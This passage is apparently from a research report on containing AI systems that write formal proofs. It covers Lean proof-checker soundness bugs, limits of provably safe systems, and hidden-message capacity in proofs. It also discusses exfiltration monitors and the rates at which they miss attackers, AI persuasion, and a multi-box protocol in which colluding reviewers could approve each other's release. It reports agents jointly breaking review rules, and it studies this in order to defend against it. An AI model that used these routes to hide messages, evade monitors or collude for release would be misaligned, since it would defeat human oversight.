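| July 22 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The kernel lacked a check, which mattered only if hostile code ran alongside it | Comparator |
| July 28 | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | The kernel lacked a check on one kind of definition | An up-to-date copy of nanoda |
| August 21 | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | The kernel reused earlier answers wrongly | nanoda |
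| August 21 | Daniel Selsam, with internal models | The kernel passed over a malformed term | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| August 21 | Daniel Selsam, with internal models | The software that the kernel runs on could corrupt its memory | Kernels that do not use that software |
| September 14 | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | Compiled code disagreed with Lean's logic | The list of permitted axioms |

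Hulin's bug created no new danger, according to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), because hostile code in that position already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Kumar's bug was more serious. On July 25, Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The bug worked even against comparator, according to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026).

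The false disproof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, which had an unrelated bug. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account of what followed. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example and reported it on July 28, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. Someone else had already reported the nanoda bug, and its fix was a week old. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report.

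An isolated proof system is particularly exposed to known bugs in its proof checker. Its copy of Lean may be a month old, while its offline library of web pages may describe bugs that have been fixed since. Operators should update the checking computer before adding newly published bug reports to the library.

The flaw that Trail of Bits found was outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows a few lines of Lean that appear to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas Anthropic's genuine formal proof took 13 million lines. The trick relied on an optional feature that runs a calculation in compiled code and accepts the result without checking it. Proofs that use this feature depend on an extra axiom, so a checker that allowed only a fixed list of three axioms would have rejected this one. The developers merged a fix for the underlying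 memory problem about three hours after the report and resolved the remaining mismatch within five days.

According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), Selsam's three bugs matter only for proofs from an untrusted source, because each needs a deliberately constructed input. A contained AI is such a source. Independent kernels did well against these bugs, but they were less independent than their different programming languages suggest. Nanoda shared one of Selsam's bugs, and lean4lean shared Kumar's because its developers had copied that part of the official design.

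The kernel is probably safer than it was before this summer, and the Riemann proof in November had to pass several kernels that already had these fixes. But so many bugs were found in one month, many with the help of AI, that these are unlikely to be the last.

Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have a $256 bet. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof passes comparator and then survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Both expect more bugs. Max doubts that people will catch every clever one. Thomas thinks they will, because they can safely examine the exported data from many angles, and a trick that fools the kernel usually looks odd from another angle.

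Thomas's argument assumes that people can see the proof. Operators who release one bit and destroy the proof lose this second defence, and they cannot repeat the check when somebody reports a new bug. It would be better to keep a sealed copy of the proof inside the environment and run each improved kernel on that copy, even if no person ever reads it.

### Very small checkers

A smaller kernel has fewer places for bugs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark cites a checker for another proof language, Metamath, written in 350 lines of Python. A programmer could read all of it in an afternoon. Each step of a Metamath proof replaces the variables in an axiom or earlier theorem with expressions. The checker only has to confirm that the replacements are consistent and that the resulting expressions match.

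The program still runs on Python, an operating system and a processor, all of which must also be trusted. Metamath has no built-in arithmetic, so its proofs must spell out calculations that Lean's kernel does itself. A Lean proof must be translated before a Metamath checker can check it, which may be a large job for a proof of millions of lines. A Metamath checker would make most sense for a system whose models write Metamath from the start.

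Another approach is to prove that the checker is correct. Candle, which Kumar helped to write, has such a proof, and lean4lean's developers are working towards one for Lean. Another checker has to verify that proof, but a bug would then have to get past both checkers.

### Proofs about programs

Operators can use the same kind of gate for computer programs. In a 2025 prototype called formal confinement, an AI inside a box could send out a program only with a proof, checked in Lean, that the program met a specification. The user wrote the specification as a precondition, which states what holds before the program runs, and a postcondition, which states what must hold when it finishes. The programs were in Imp, a toy language with little more than variables, arithmetic, conditions and loops. For example:

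```
precondition:   n ≥ 0
program:        i := 0; s := 0;
                while i < n do (i := i + 1; s := s + i)
postcondition:  s = n(n + 1)/2
```

A proof covers every value of n, not just the ones that could be tested, using an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here the invariant is "s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n". It holds at the start, when i and s are both 0. Each round raises i by 1 and adds the new i to s, and since i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, the invariant still holds. When the loop stops, i equals n, which gives the postcondition.

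Writing the proof took between 1.5 and 4.2 times as many tokens as writing the program. That is a small overhead compared with the proof of the seL4 kernel, but Imp programs are tiny. According to an attendee's notes from the *Toronto AI Safety Meetup* (2025), the method did not work well with the leading models of the time.

Imp has no files, network or clock, so its programs satisfy most of Lampson's rules for confinement automatically. A specification for a realistic language would have to cover all three. Specifications of this kind also usually don't require the program to finish. A program that loops forever meets any postcondition, because a postcondition only has to hold when the program finishes.

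By 2026, AI could do this for much larger programs. Ten AI agents wrote a version of the widely used compression software zlib in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI then attacked the code with more than 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the program's own code. Proof had worked very well for the properties somebody had thought to specify, but the AI could crash the part that reads archive files, which the proofs did not cover, and it found a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs.

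### The dispute over provably safe systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that most kinds of dangerous technology, including AI chips, drones and machines that synthesise DNA, should act only with a valid proof that the action meets a specification. People would write the specifications with help from AI. AI would write the programs and the proofs, but not the checker. Neural networks are too messy to verify, so they would only discover methods, which other tools would rewrite as ordinary code. In a small demonstration described in Tegmark's talk, researchers trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted its method as a Python program, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly.

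The gate is attractive because it works regardless of the AI's goals. However intelligent the AI is, it cannot prove a false theorem, and checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find one.

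That argument is correct in principle, but it helps less than it seems to. One can always prove a finite machine safe by checking every state it can reach, but a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A safe system may therefore have no proof short enough for anyone to find. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system to be provably safe from the start, instead of building it first and looking for a proof later.

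Kang and Kim agree that tests cannot replace proof. Logicians call "this theorem has a proof" a Σ₁ statement, because one example is enough to prove it, and "no input ever breaks this sandbox" a Π₁ statement, because it covers every case. Passing a finite list of tests does not prove a Π₁ statement if the list leaves out even one case. But a safety proof still depends on a sound checker, consistent axioms, a specification that matches what people intended, and a real system that behaves like its mathematical model.

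The axioms are the least of these worries, since mathematicians have relied on much the same ones for a century. The match between the model and reality is the hardest to secure, because an attacker can keep testing it. Before the July breach, OpenAI's tests of its sandbox treated the package service only as a way to fetch software. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the AI models would still have escaped.

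Critics think this gap is far wider outside computing. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with one, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to derive strong guarantees. The specification for a DNA synthesiser would have to say which molecules harm people. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, but welcomes formally verified software as an addition to other safety work.

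A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* says that engineers already have formal models and safe design rules, and that some are now putting them into Lean. This is a good answer for bridges and circuits, where designers can stay within conditions they understand, but a weak one for biology, where an attacker could look for something the model leaves out.

Social harms are harder still, because nobody has a definition of manipulation that a program could check. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest stopping armies of persuasive bots by requiring proof that an account belongs to a human. That can be checked, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, since a human can post what a bot wrote. Their example of an easily specified property is that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. It has the same weakness, because a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials.

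A system that only proves theorems avoids most of this dispute, because a theorem about prime numbers does not need a model of the physical world. The dispute matters again when somebody acts on the result. For example, a proof that a new encryption method is secure may not account for the power a chip draws while using it.

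## What else can a full proof carry out of the system?

Even a perfect proof checker would let hidden messages through, because a theorem usually has an enormous number of valid proofs and the AI can choose one that encodes a message. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano imagines a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis that also encodes a threat, which tricks its readers into giving the AI more influence.

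If an AI could submit any of M valid proofs of a theorem, a reader who knows which message each one stands for can learn up to log₂ M bits from its choice. If a proof has 200 places where the author can choose between two options, and no choice restricts the others, there are 2²⁰⁰ valid proofs. The AI can then send 200 bits, which is most of a 256-bit key. Some choices carry more than one bit. For example, twelve lemmas that do not depend on one another can appear in about 479 million orders, so their order can carry nearly 29 bits.

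This figure is an upper limit, because an honest author's choices carry no message. It holds however the AI encodes a message, and it grows with the length of the proof. If one line in a hundred of the 17-million-line Riemann proof offered a free two-way choice, the proof could carry 170,000 bits, or about 21 kilobytes, which is enough for several pages of text.

### Removing the author's choices

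Operators can reduce M before anything leaves the environment, but each method costs the reader something.

| What leaves | What the AI can still choose | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| The proof without its invented names and comments | The steps, their order and the intermediate claims | No hints about what each part is for |
| The proof in a canonical form | The underlying argument | Some helpful intermediate claims disappear |
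| A separate program's own proof, based on a short outline | The outline | The program may fail, or find a clumsier proof |
| The statements of the lemmas only | Which lemmas to state | Readers must prove the lemmas or trust the operators |

A proof's author has a lot of freedom in choosing names. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, trained a simple language model on the source code of Mathlib and measured how well it predicted other Lean code. OpenAI's library of AI-written proofs took 7.00 bits per token to encode, against 5.15 for Mathlib files the model had not seen. Names accounted for 76% of the gap. Odd names are not evidence of hidden messages, but the gate can easily replace them with x1, x2 and so on, delete the comments and let a fixed program set the spacing. The proof stays valid because the kernel's rules do not depend on names.

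A fixed program can convert each proof to a standard version, called a canonical form, so that proofs which differ only on the surface become identical. The use of intermediate claims is an obvious thing to standardize. For example, an author could prove a ≤ c + 1 directly or first prove a ≤ c as a separate claim. In a sample of 96 OpenAI projects, Aryal found that 40% of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

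Removing every such claim can be ruinous, because the program must then copy the claim's proof to each place that relies on it. Some Mathlib proofs would grow by a factor of between 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁵⁰. A better rule is to keep a separate claim only if it makes the whole proof shorter. For a claim whose proof has size s and which the author uses u times, Aryal's condition is:

```
(u − 1) × s > u + 1
```

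A claim with a proof of size 10 and three uses passes, since 20 is more than 4. A claim with one use never passes. Many of the claims that fail would still help readers, because 74% of Mathlib's intermediate claims have a single use and serve to organise the argument. No rule of this kind merges two different arguments, so if the AI can prove a lemma either by algebra or by counting, it can still choose which proof to send.

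A second model can change the argument itself. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a model to propose shorter versions of AI-written Lean proofs, kept the shortest version that Lean accepted, and repeated the process. This cut proofs by an average of 87% on one set of competition problems and 57% on a harder set, and one proof went from 1,097 tokens to 76. *Lean Refactor* (2026) reports cuts of 70–88% on competition problems but only 20–34% on human-written research-level proofs, which presumably contain less padding. Unlike most of these measures, shortening probably helps the reader. But the second model starts from the AI's text, so some of the AI's choices may survive. Gu and colleagues also found that long proofs were the hardest to shorten.

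Giving the second program only an outline of the AI's proof, such as a list of ten lemmas, is safer than giving it the full proof. Operators can limit how much information the outline carries by fixing a compression program in advance and rejecting any outline that compresses to more than, say, 2,000 bits. Only about 2²⁰⁰⁰ outlines can pass this test, so the AI's choice among them conveys about 2,000 bits at most. At 7 bits per token, 2,000 bits is roughly 285 tokens, enough for ten lemmas of modest length.

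The second program then has to fill the gaps. When Gu and colleagues prepared their training data, one model split solutions into steps and another proved 145,000 of the 307,000 nontrivial steps, or 47%. If each step of a ten-step outline had that chance of being proved, independently of the others, the whole outline would succeed about once in 1,800 attempts. Provers have improved greatly since then, and some of the unproved steps may have been false, but an outline for an open problem would also contain much harder steps. The AI can make the gaps smaller by adding lemmas, but this makes the outline longer, so it can carry more out of the system.

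If the operators publish only the lemma statements, nobody has to find a second proof before release. Specialists could probably reconstruct many of the arguments. Until they did, they would have to take the operators' word that the checker had accepted each lemma, unless the operators also published a zero-knowledge proof of this.

### Why not release the shortest proof?

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* points out that releasing only the shortest proof, with ties broken alphabetically, would leave the AI no choice over which proof is released. But finding that proof by trying every possible text in order is infeasible even if the proof is only a few lines long.

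Better search algorithms are unlikely to make the idea work. *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (2019) shows that finding a proof reasonably close to the shortest is at least as hard as every problem in NP, even in Resolution, a very simple proof system that most modern solvers for logical formulas rely on. According to *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025), researchers know of only one non-trivial system, a restricted version of Resolution, that allows anything close to an efficient search. These results describe the worst case, so some theorems will be easier. But if a proof only had to be close to the shortest, the AI would still have some choice of which proof to give.

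A proposal called *gatekeeper variation* would accept only questions that come with a formal proof that they have a single valid answer. That works for some calculations, but it can't work for ordinary proofs, because adding a useless step to a valid proof makes a different valid proof. A commenter objected that a general AI is most useful for ambiguous problems, which this proposal would reject.

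### How well do models hide messages?

Steganography is hiding a message inside material that looks ordinary. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) describes a procedure for doing this with a language model. An English summary of a proof could therefore contain a hidden text as long as the summary.

Models do much worse when they have to hide a message unaided while they write. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) asked 34 models to answer everyday questions while hiding a given sequence of numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 hid eight digits correctly every time without a monitoring model noticing, but the sequences were simple runs such as 1 to 8. No model hid 16 or more digits without a mistake. In a harder test, five models had to solve a second problem in the hidden text. Their success rate was at most 11% on any type of problem, and usually zero.

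These results are a poor guide to what a contained research system could do. Newer models have replaced the ones Karpov tested, and accuracy had already risen from one version of Claude Opus to the next. Karpov also switched off the models' private reasoning where possible. A model that writes Lean proofs has days to work and a sandbox for running code, so it could use a program to do the encoding.

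Models can also be trained to hide messages. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) reports on five open models trained to carry 32-bit secrets in their answers. Their average scores on ordinary tests fell by between 0.8% and 6.4%, so such tests would hardly have exposed them. Probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity, distinguished them from the unmodified versions. Operators who hold a model's weights can use such probes, but they may have no clean version for comparison if the model learned to hide messages during its original training.

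Searching the text for known patterns is less reliable. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models six rules for hiding short messages and examined 7,200 of the resulting texts. In 706 texts they could reconstruct the message from patterns the rules had not specified, and 675 of these came from one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. In another comparison, they found 168 texts from which a simple program could extract the message but the model meant to read it could not. A failed attempt to decode a text is therefore weak evidence that it contains no hidden message. They found some of the unexpected patterns only by studying the texts, so there may be others.

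In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that comparison with "normal" text is circular, because nobody has a sample of model-written reasoning known to be free of hidden content. They propose comparing how much a text helps two readers of similar ability, only one of whom is suspected of knowing the code. If a proof raises the suspected reader's score on a related task from 40% to 70%, and the other reader's from 40% to 50%, the suspected reader has gained 20 percentage points more, which suggests that it got something from the proof that the other could not.

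This could work well for models that exchange proofs inside the environment. It is of little use at the release gate, where the operators don't know who the intended reader is and can't test them. For material that leaves the environment, removing the choices a model could use to encode a message is a better defence than looking for messages.

### Re-running the model

Operators can also check whether a text really came from the model they meant to run. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one with the help of random numbers. These numbers come from a starting value called the seed, so a second computer with the same model and seed can repeat the choice. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use this to limit what a compromised server can hide in a model's answers:

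1. A gateway records every input, output and seed.
2. A separate, trusted computer re-runs a random sample of them.
3. It flags tokens that the model would have been very unlikely to produce with that seed.

Small rounding differences between the computers sometimes change a token even when nobody has interfered, and an attacker can hide messages among these mismatches. For one model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the output's capacity this way. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The estimate assumes that the records and the second computer are trustworthy, and that the server has no other way to send data.

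Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover a model that leaks information as part of its intended behaviour. This is a serious gap for a contained AI, because if the model itself chooses words that carry a message, an honest re-run produces the same words and the check detects nothing. The check is still worth having against models that take over the server they run on, which is plausible after the July 2026 breach at OpenAI.

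A patient attacker might alter so few tokens that no single answer looks suspicious. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore combines evidence from many answers into one number, which starts at 1. If one honest answer in ten contains a certain kind of mismatch, the monitor might multiply this number by 2.8 after each answer with a mismatch and by 0.8 after any other. For an honest server the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the number doesn't tend to grow. If an attack raised the rate to one answer in two, the number would pass 200 after about 13 answers.

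In that design, setting the alarm at 200 keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1% however long the monitor runs, as long as honest traffic still resembles the traffic used to set it up. In tests on four models, the monitor caught every attacker who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed could deviate only where rounding might explain the difference. The monitor caught them on one model when they sent 0.026 bits per token, but on another it missed them at 0.030 bits per token throughout a test of 250 answers. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key would take only about 8,400 tokens, while sending a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 trillion.

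### Theorems that steer and prose that persuades

An AI can influence readers who don't know any hidden code by choosing which results to publish. If it has proved 1,000 lemmas and may publish ten, it has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible selections, so its choice can carry about 78 bits. The effect on research could matter more than the number of bits. For example, the AI might publish proofs that an encryption method resists every known type of attack while withholding a new attack that breaks it. The published theorems would all be true, and engineers might adopt the method because of them.

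A new mathematical framework could have a longer-lasting effect. Its definitions make some questions easy to ask and others awkward, and once many papers depend on it, few mathematicians will want to start again with a different one. No checker can determine whether an AI proposed a framework because it was fruitful or because it would steer mathematicians away from certain questions.

Operators can limit this influence by choosing the theorems before the work starts and publishing every result, or a random selection, instead of the ones the AI prefers. They would then lose the suggestions that made Claude useful to Alpöge. A compromise is to let the AI propose lemmas for a theorem people have chosen, but not new research programmes.

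An AI can influence people more directly through prose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000, shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by about 21 pence out of a possible £1, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

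The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

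These results transfer only partly to mathematicians who read a proof. The participants were online volunteers discussing policy, with no checker to settle the argument. AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). A checker can verify a proof, but it can't decide whether the result is important or whether the next problem justifies looser containment. Mathematicians have no special protection against persuasion on the second question, and enthusiasm for the mathematics might even make it harder to judge.

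### Who reads what, and in which format

The experiment with the slowed-down AI supports a strict limit on prose. Operators could allow one short summary per proof, with fixed headings and no conversation. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, since even the restricted AI shifted opinion by almost 10 points. These results fit Babcock and colleagues' advice against two-way conversations with a capable untrusted AI.

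A few mathematicians could read the stripped formal proof inside the environment and explain it to everyone else in their own words. This would destroy any hidden message that depended on the AI's wording, but not one encoded in its choice of ideas. These readers should have no say over the release gate or the containment rules, so that an AI gains less by persuading them. For a proof of millions of lines, they could read only the outline and a few important lemmas, so their explanation would be less detailed.

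Anything the system sends out should be plain text in a small set of visible characters, without images or links. This removes places where information could be hidden without a human reader ever noticing, and it hardly inconveniences mathematicians.

Some of the system's proofs will be used to train other models, because developers train on AI-written proofs, as Gu and colleagues did. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a model instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the obsession. The paper attributes this to LoRA, a training method that uses less compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. If this is right, the danger depends on how other people train their models, which the operators of a contained system cannot control after publication.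 They can control how much of the AI's own writing they publish. If a separate program derives the proof from a short outline, other models are exposed to much less of that writing.

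## Can isolated AI systems review one another's proofs?

A proof checker cannot determine whether a specification is the right one or whether an argument that nobody has formalised is sound. People can judge both, but slowly, so the example system gives much of this work to its reviewing models, which may be no more trustworthy than the models that write the proofs.

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes that AI systems check one another without any human involvement. It imagines a time when developers can build superintelligences, AI systems that surpass every human in all cognitive respects, but nobody knows whether any of them is aligned. An aligned system is roughly one that has goals people would want it to have. Under the proposal, the systems have to prove to each other that they are aligned.

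### The multi-box protocol

Operators put several superintelligences, which must differ greatly from one another, into separate "boxes". The systems cannot talk to people or directly to each other. They can only post certain kinds of entry to a shared record:

1. A system may ask to change its own software or hardware, with the long-term aim of becoming aligned. The others judge whether the change would make it more able or willing to escape, and whether new hardware fits its budget.
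2. When a system believes it is aligned, it posts a proof of this in ordinary language. External monitors attach a description of its current hardware and software, which it cannot edit.
3. The others validate the proof or point out a flaw in it. No system may see another's verdicts.
4. Any system may report a hidden message in another's posts. If the others confirm the report, the protocol terminates the author.
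5. Correct judgments earn reputation and incorrect ones lose it. A confirmed report of a hidden message earns an extremely large amount.
6. A system leaves its box when it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have validated its proof.

Because no person takes part, the protocol finds the "consistent group", the largest set of systems in which every pair agrees often enough, and treats that group's majority vote as the truth. Negozio compares this to a professor questioning students who blame a flat tyre for missing an exam. If the professor asks each student separately which tyre it was, honest students will name the same one and liars probably won't.

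### The theorem behind the consistent group

In Negozio's model, an honest reviewer gives the correct verdict on each item except for occasional random errors, which are independent of everyone else's. Two honest reviewers with the same error rate ε agree when both are right or both are wrong:

```
expected agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²
```

With an error rate of 5%, this is 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 90.5%. Negozio assumes that any pair with at least one dishonest member agrees only 50% of the time. If the systems judge enough items, the two kinds of pair separate, and a threshold between them picks out exactly the honest systems. For n systems and m judged items, the probability that this works is at least

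```
1 − 2·C(n,2)·exp(−2mγ²)
```

C(n,2) is the number of pairs, and γ is the maximum allowed difference between a pair's observed and expected agreement. With γ = 0.2, observed agreement stays above 70.5% for honest pairs and below 70% for all others, so a threshold just fits between them. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so 99% confidence requires 90 × exp(−0.08m) to be at most 0.01, which takes about m = 114 items.

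The number of items needed depends only slightly on the number of systems and much more on the error rate. A hundred systems would need only 173 items. But if honest reviewers were wrong 20% of the time, honest pairs would agree on only 68% of items, γ would have to be below 0.09, and ten systems would need more than 560 items.

### Agreement without honesty

The theorem follows from its assumptions, but the assumption that a dishonest system agrees with an honest reviewer exactly half the time is far too narrow. Because the model treats errors as random, this can happen only if the dishonest system is right exactly half the time. The theorem therefore covers only dishonest reviewers whose verdicts are no better than chance, and a system pursuing a goal has no reason to review proofs that way.

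Two systems that reject everything agree 100% of the time without communicating. They may also agree often with the honest reviewers, because most difficult proofs are wrong. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes 16 AI-written proofs of research problems. Mathematicians found flaws in 13 of them, even though the researchers had left out the most error-prone system. On such a set, an honest reviewer with a 5% error rate would reject 78% of the proofs, so a system that always rejected would agree with it that often. This is well above the threshold of about 70%, so the system would join the consistent group.

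If six of the ten systems did this, they would outvote the four honest ones and nothing would leave a box, which is at least safe. It would be worse if six systems judged everything honestly except proofs that would free a system, which they always approved. Suppose that five of the 114 items are such proofs. Even if one of these systems disagreed with an honest reviewer on all five, the two would still agree on about 86% of all the items. The six would have excellent reputations and a majority in the consistent group, and could release any system they chose.

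The systems would not need to communicate to coordinate. Negozio assumes that they all want to be released, and the protocol gives a large bonus for validating a proof that leads to a release, so "approve every release" is an obvious policy for each of them to reach alone. A system can follow that policy without any definition of alignment, so the policy isn't ruled out by Negozio's argument that liars could not settle on the same false definition because there are infinitely many false ones and only one true one.

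Something similar has happened with current models. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* describes an experiment at Stanford and Georgia Tech in which pairs of AI agents checked each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the logs averaged 5,289 characters and the agents could send at most 1,000 a turn. They earned points for verdicts that matched the truth, and most of the work was correct. In 94% of the sequences, the pairs at some point broke the rule together. Some negotiated openly, but pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 mostly reached the same decision in parallel without discussing it. The agents could chat, so they were not isolated in Negozio's sense, but a shared incentive was apparently enough for many of them to break the rule without negotiating.

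Negozio suggests an extra safeguard that depends less on agreement. Operators could run several independent groups, wait until each has a candidate for release, and let every candidate inspect the full history of the other groups. A single aligned candidate could then block the release of all the others. This veto is sounder than a vote, although a single system that always objects could also block every release.

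### The output is the AI itself

A contained research system releases a proof, which people can check again later and withdraw if it is wrong. The multi-box protocol instead releases a superintelligence, which people could not count on recalling if it had fooled its reviewers. After the first release, a previously released system audits each new candidate, but this audit adds no protection if the first release was a mistake.

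The claim under review is also much harder to check than a theorem. Negozio deliberately gives no formal definition of "aligned" and expects superintelligences to infer the meaning from how people use the word, so a proof checker has no specification to check the claim against.

The paper leaves the physical boxes to others, including any shielding against radio signals, sound and heat. It also doesn't explain how to make superintelligences that differ enough from one another. Negozio acknowledges that using many boxes increases the risk that at least one system escapes. For example, if each of ten boxes had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be nearly 10%.

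For proofs of ordinary theorems, using reviewers who can't see each other's verdicts is still worth considering. Its value depends on how independent and how good the reviewers are.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Suppose seven honest reviewers each misjudge 5% of proofs. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about once in 5,200 proofs. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be wrong once in 20, and they will agree every time. So a high rate of agreement isn't enough to show that reviewers are reliable.

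Current models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Negozio relies on a conjecture that the opinions of intelligent agents converge on the truth as their intelligence grows. These results suggest that, so far, models also converge on the same mistakes.

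A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. For k reviewers whose errors have an average correlation ρ (0 if the errors are independent, 1 if they always coincide), the effective number is

```
k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)
```

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality.

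Stronger models were even less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker, openly available models to a panel of strong ones roughly doubled the effective number of votes, but it didn't produce the most accurate majority, because the weaker models were wrong more often.

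Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to tell which one.

None of these tests involved mathematical proofs, and some of the questions were matters of judgment. Mistakes in proofs may spread less easily because they are more clear-cut, but the evidence on proof review offers little support for this.

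### How well do models review proofs?

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, asked models to judge 888 AI-written proofs of university-level problems. Experts had already marked each proof as valid or invalid. The researchers also trained a specialised reviewer, which read each proof eight times and accepted it only if it found no fatal error on any reading. The last column below applies their results to a batch in which 13 of every 16 proofs are flawed, the same proportion as among the research proofs above.

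| Reviewer | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 79% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71% | 78% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 96% | 74% |
| Specialised reviewer, eight readings | 85% | 79% | 45% |

The figures for the specialised reviewer come from a smaller set of 94 proofs, so they are less certain, but they imply that nearly half the proofs it accepted in such a batch would be wrong. Newer models presumably do better, but they would have to do much better before their approval was good evidence that a proof of a difficult conjecture is correct.

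The eight readings also show that repetition helps little. A single reading caught 77% of the invalid proofs, but 15% still passed all eight because the reviewer tended to overlook the same errors each time. If the readings had been independent, about eight invalid proofs in a million would have passed them all.

Models that were good at writing proofs were usually also good at rejecting invalid ones, but the skills are not the same. GPT-5.5 made few reasoning errors in its own proofs but overlooked many in other models' proofs. It also rejected valid proofs for harmless omissions. When Kong and colleagues also required sound reasons for each verdict, GPT-5.5's success rate on invalid proofs fell from 73% to 55%.

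Deliberate errors are a better model of a hostile author. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted subtle mistakes in 48 solutions to olympiad problems and measured how closely models' marks matched experts' marks. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two experts reached 0.76 with each other, while no model exceeded 0.53 when it had no correct solution for comparison.

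Results were more encouraging in some tests that gave the reviewers a correct proof. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested three inexpensive models that had both a correct proof and a marking scheme. When all three passed a proof, human graders had also passed it 85.5% of the time. Reviewing a proof of an open conjecture would be harder because there is no correct proof to give the reviewers.

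Checking each step separately may help AI reviewers find errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that ordinary AI reviewers failed to detect flawed statements in research-level proofs, whereas a strict step-by-step reviewer caught the flaw in all ten invalid proofs. It passed eight of the 11 valid proofs but not the other three, because of unstated conventions. With only 21 proofs, the result is promising but far from conclusive.

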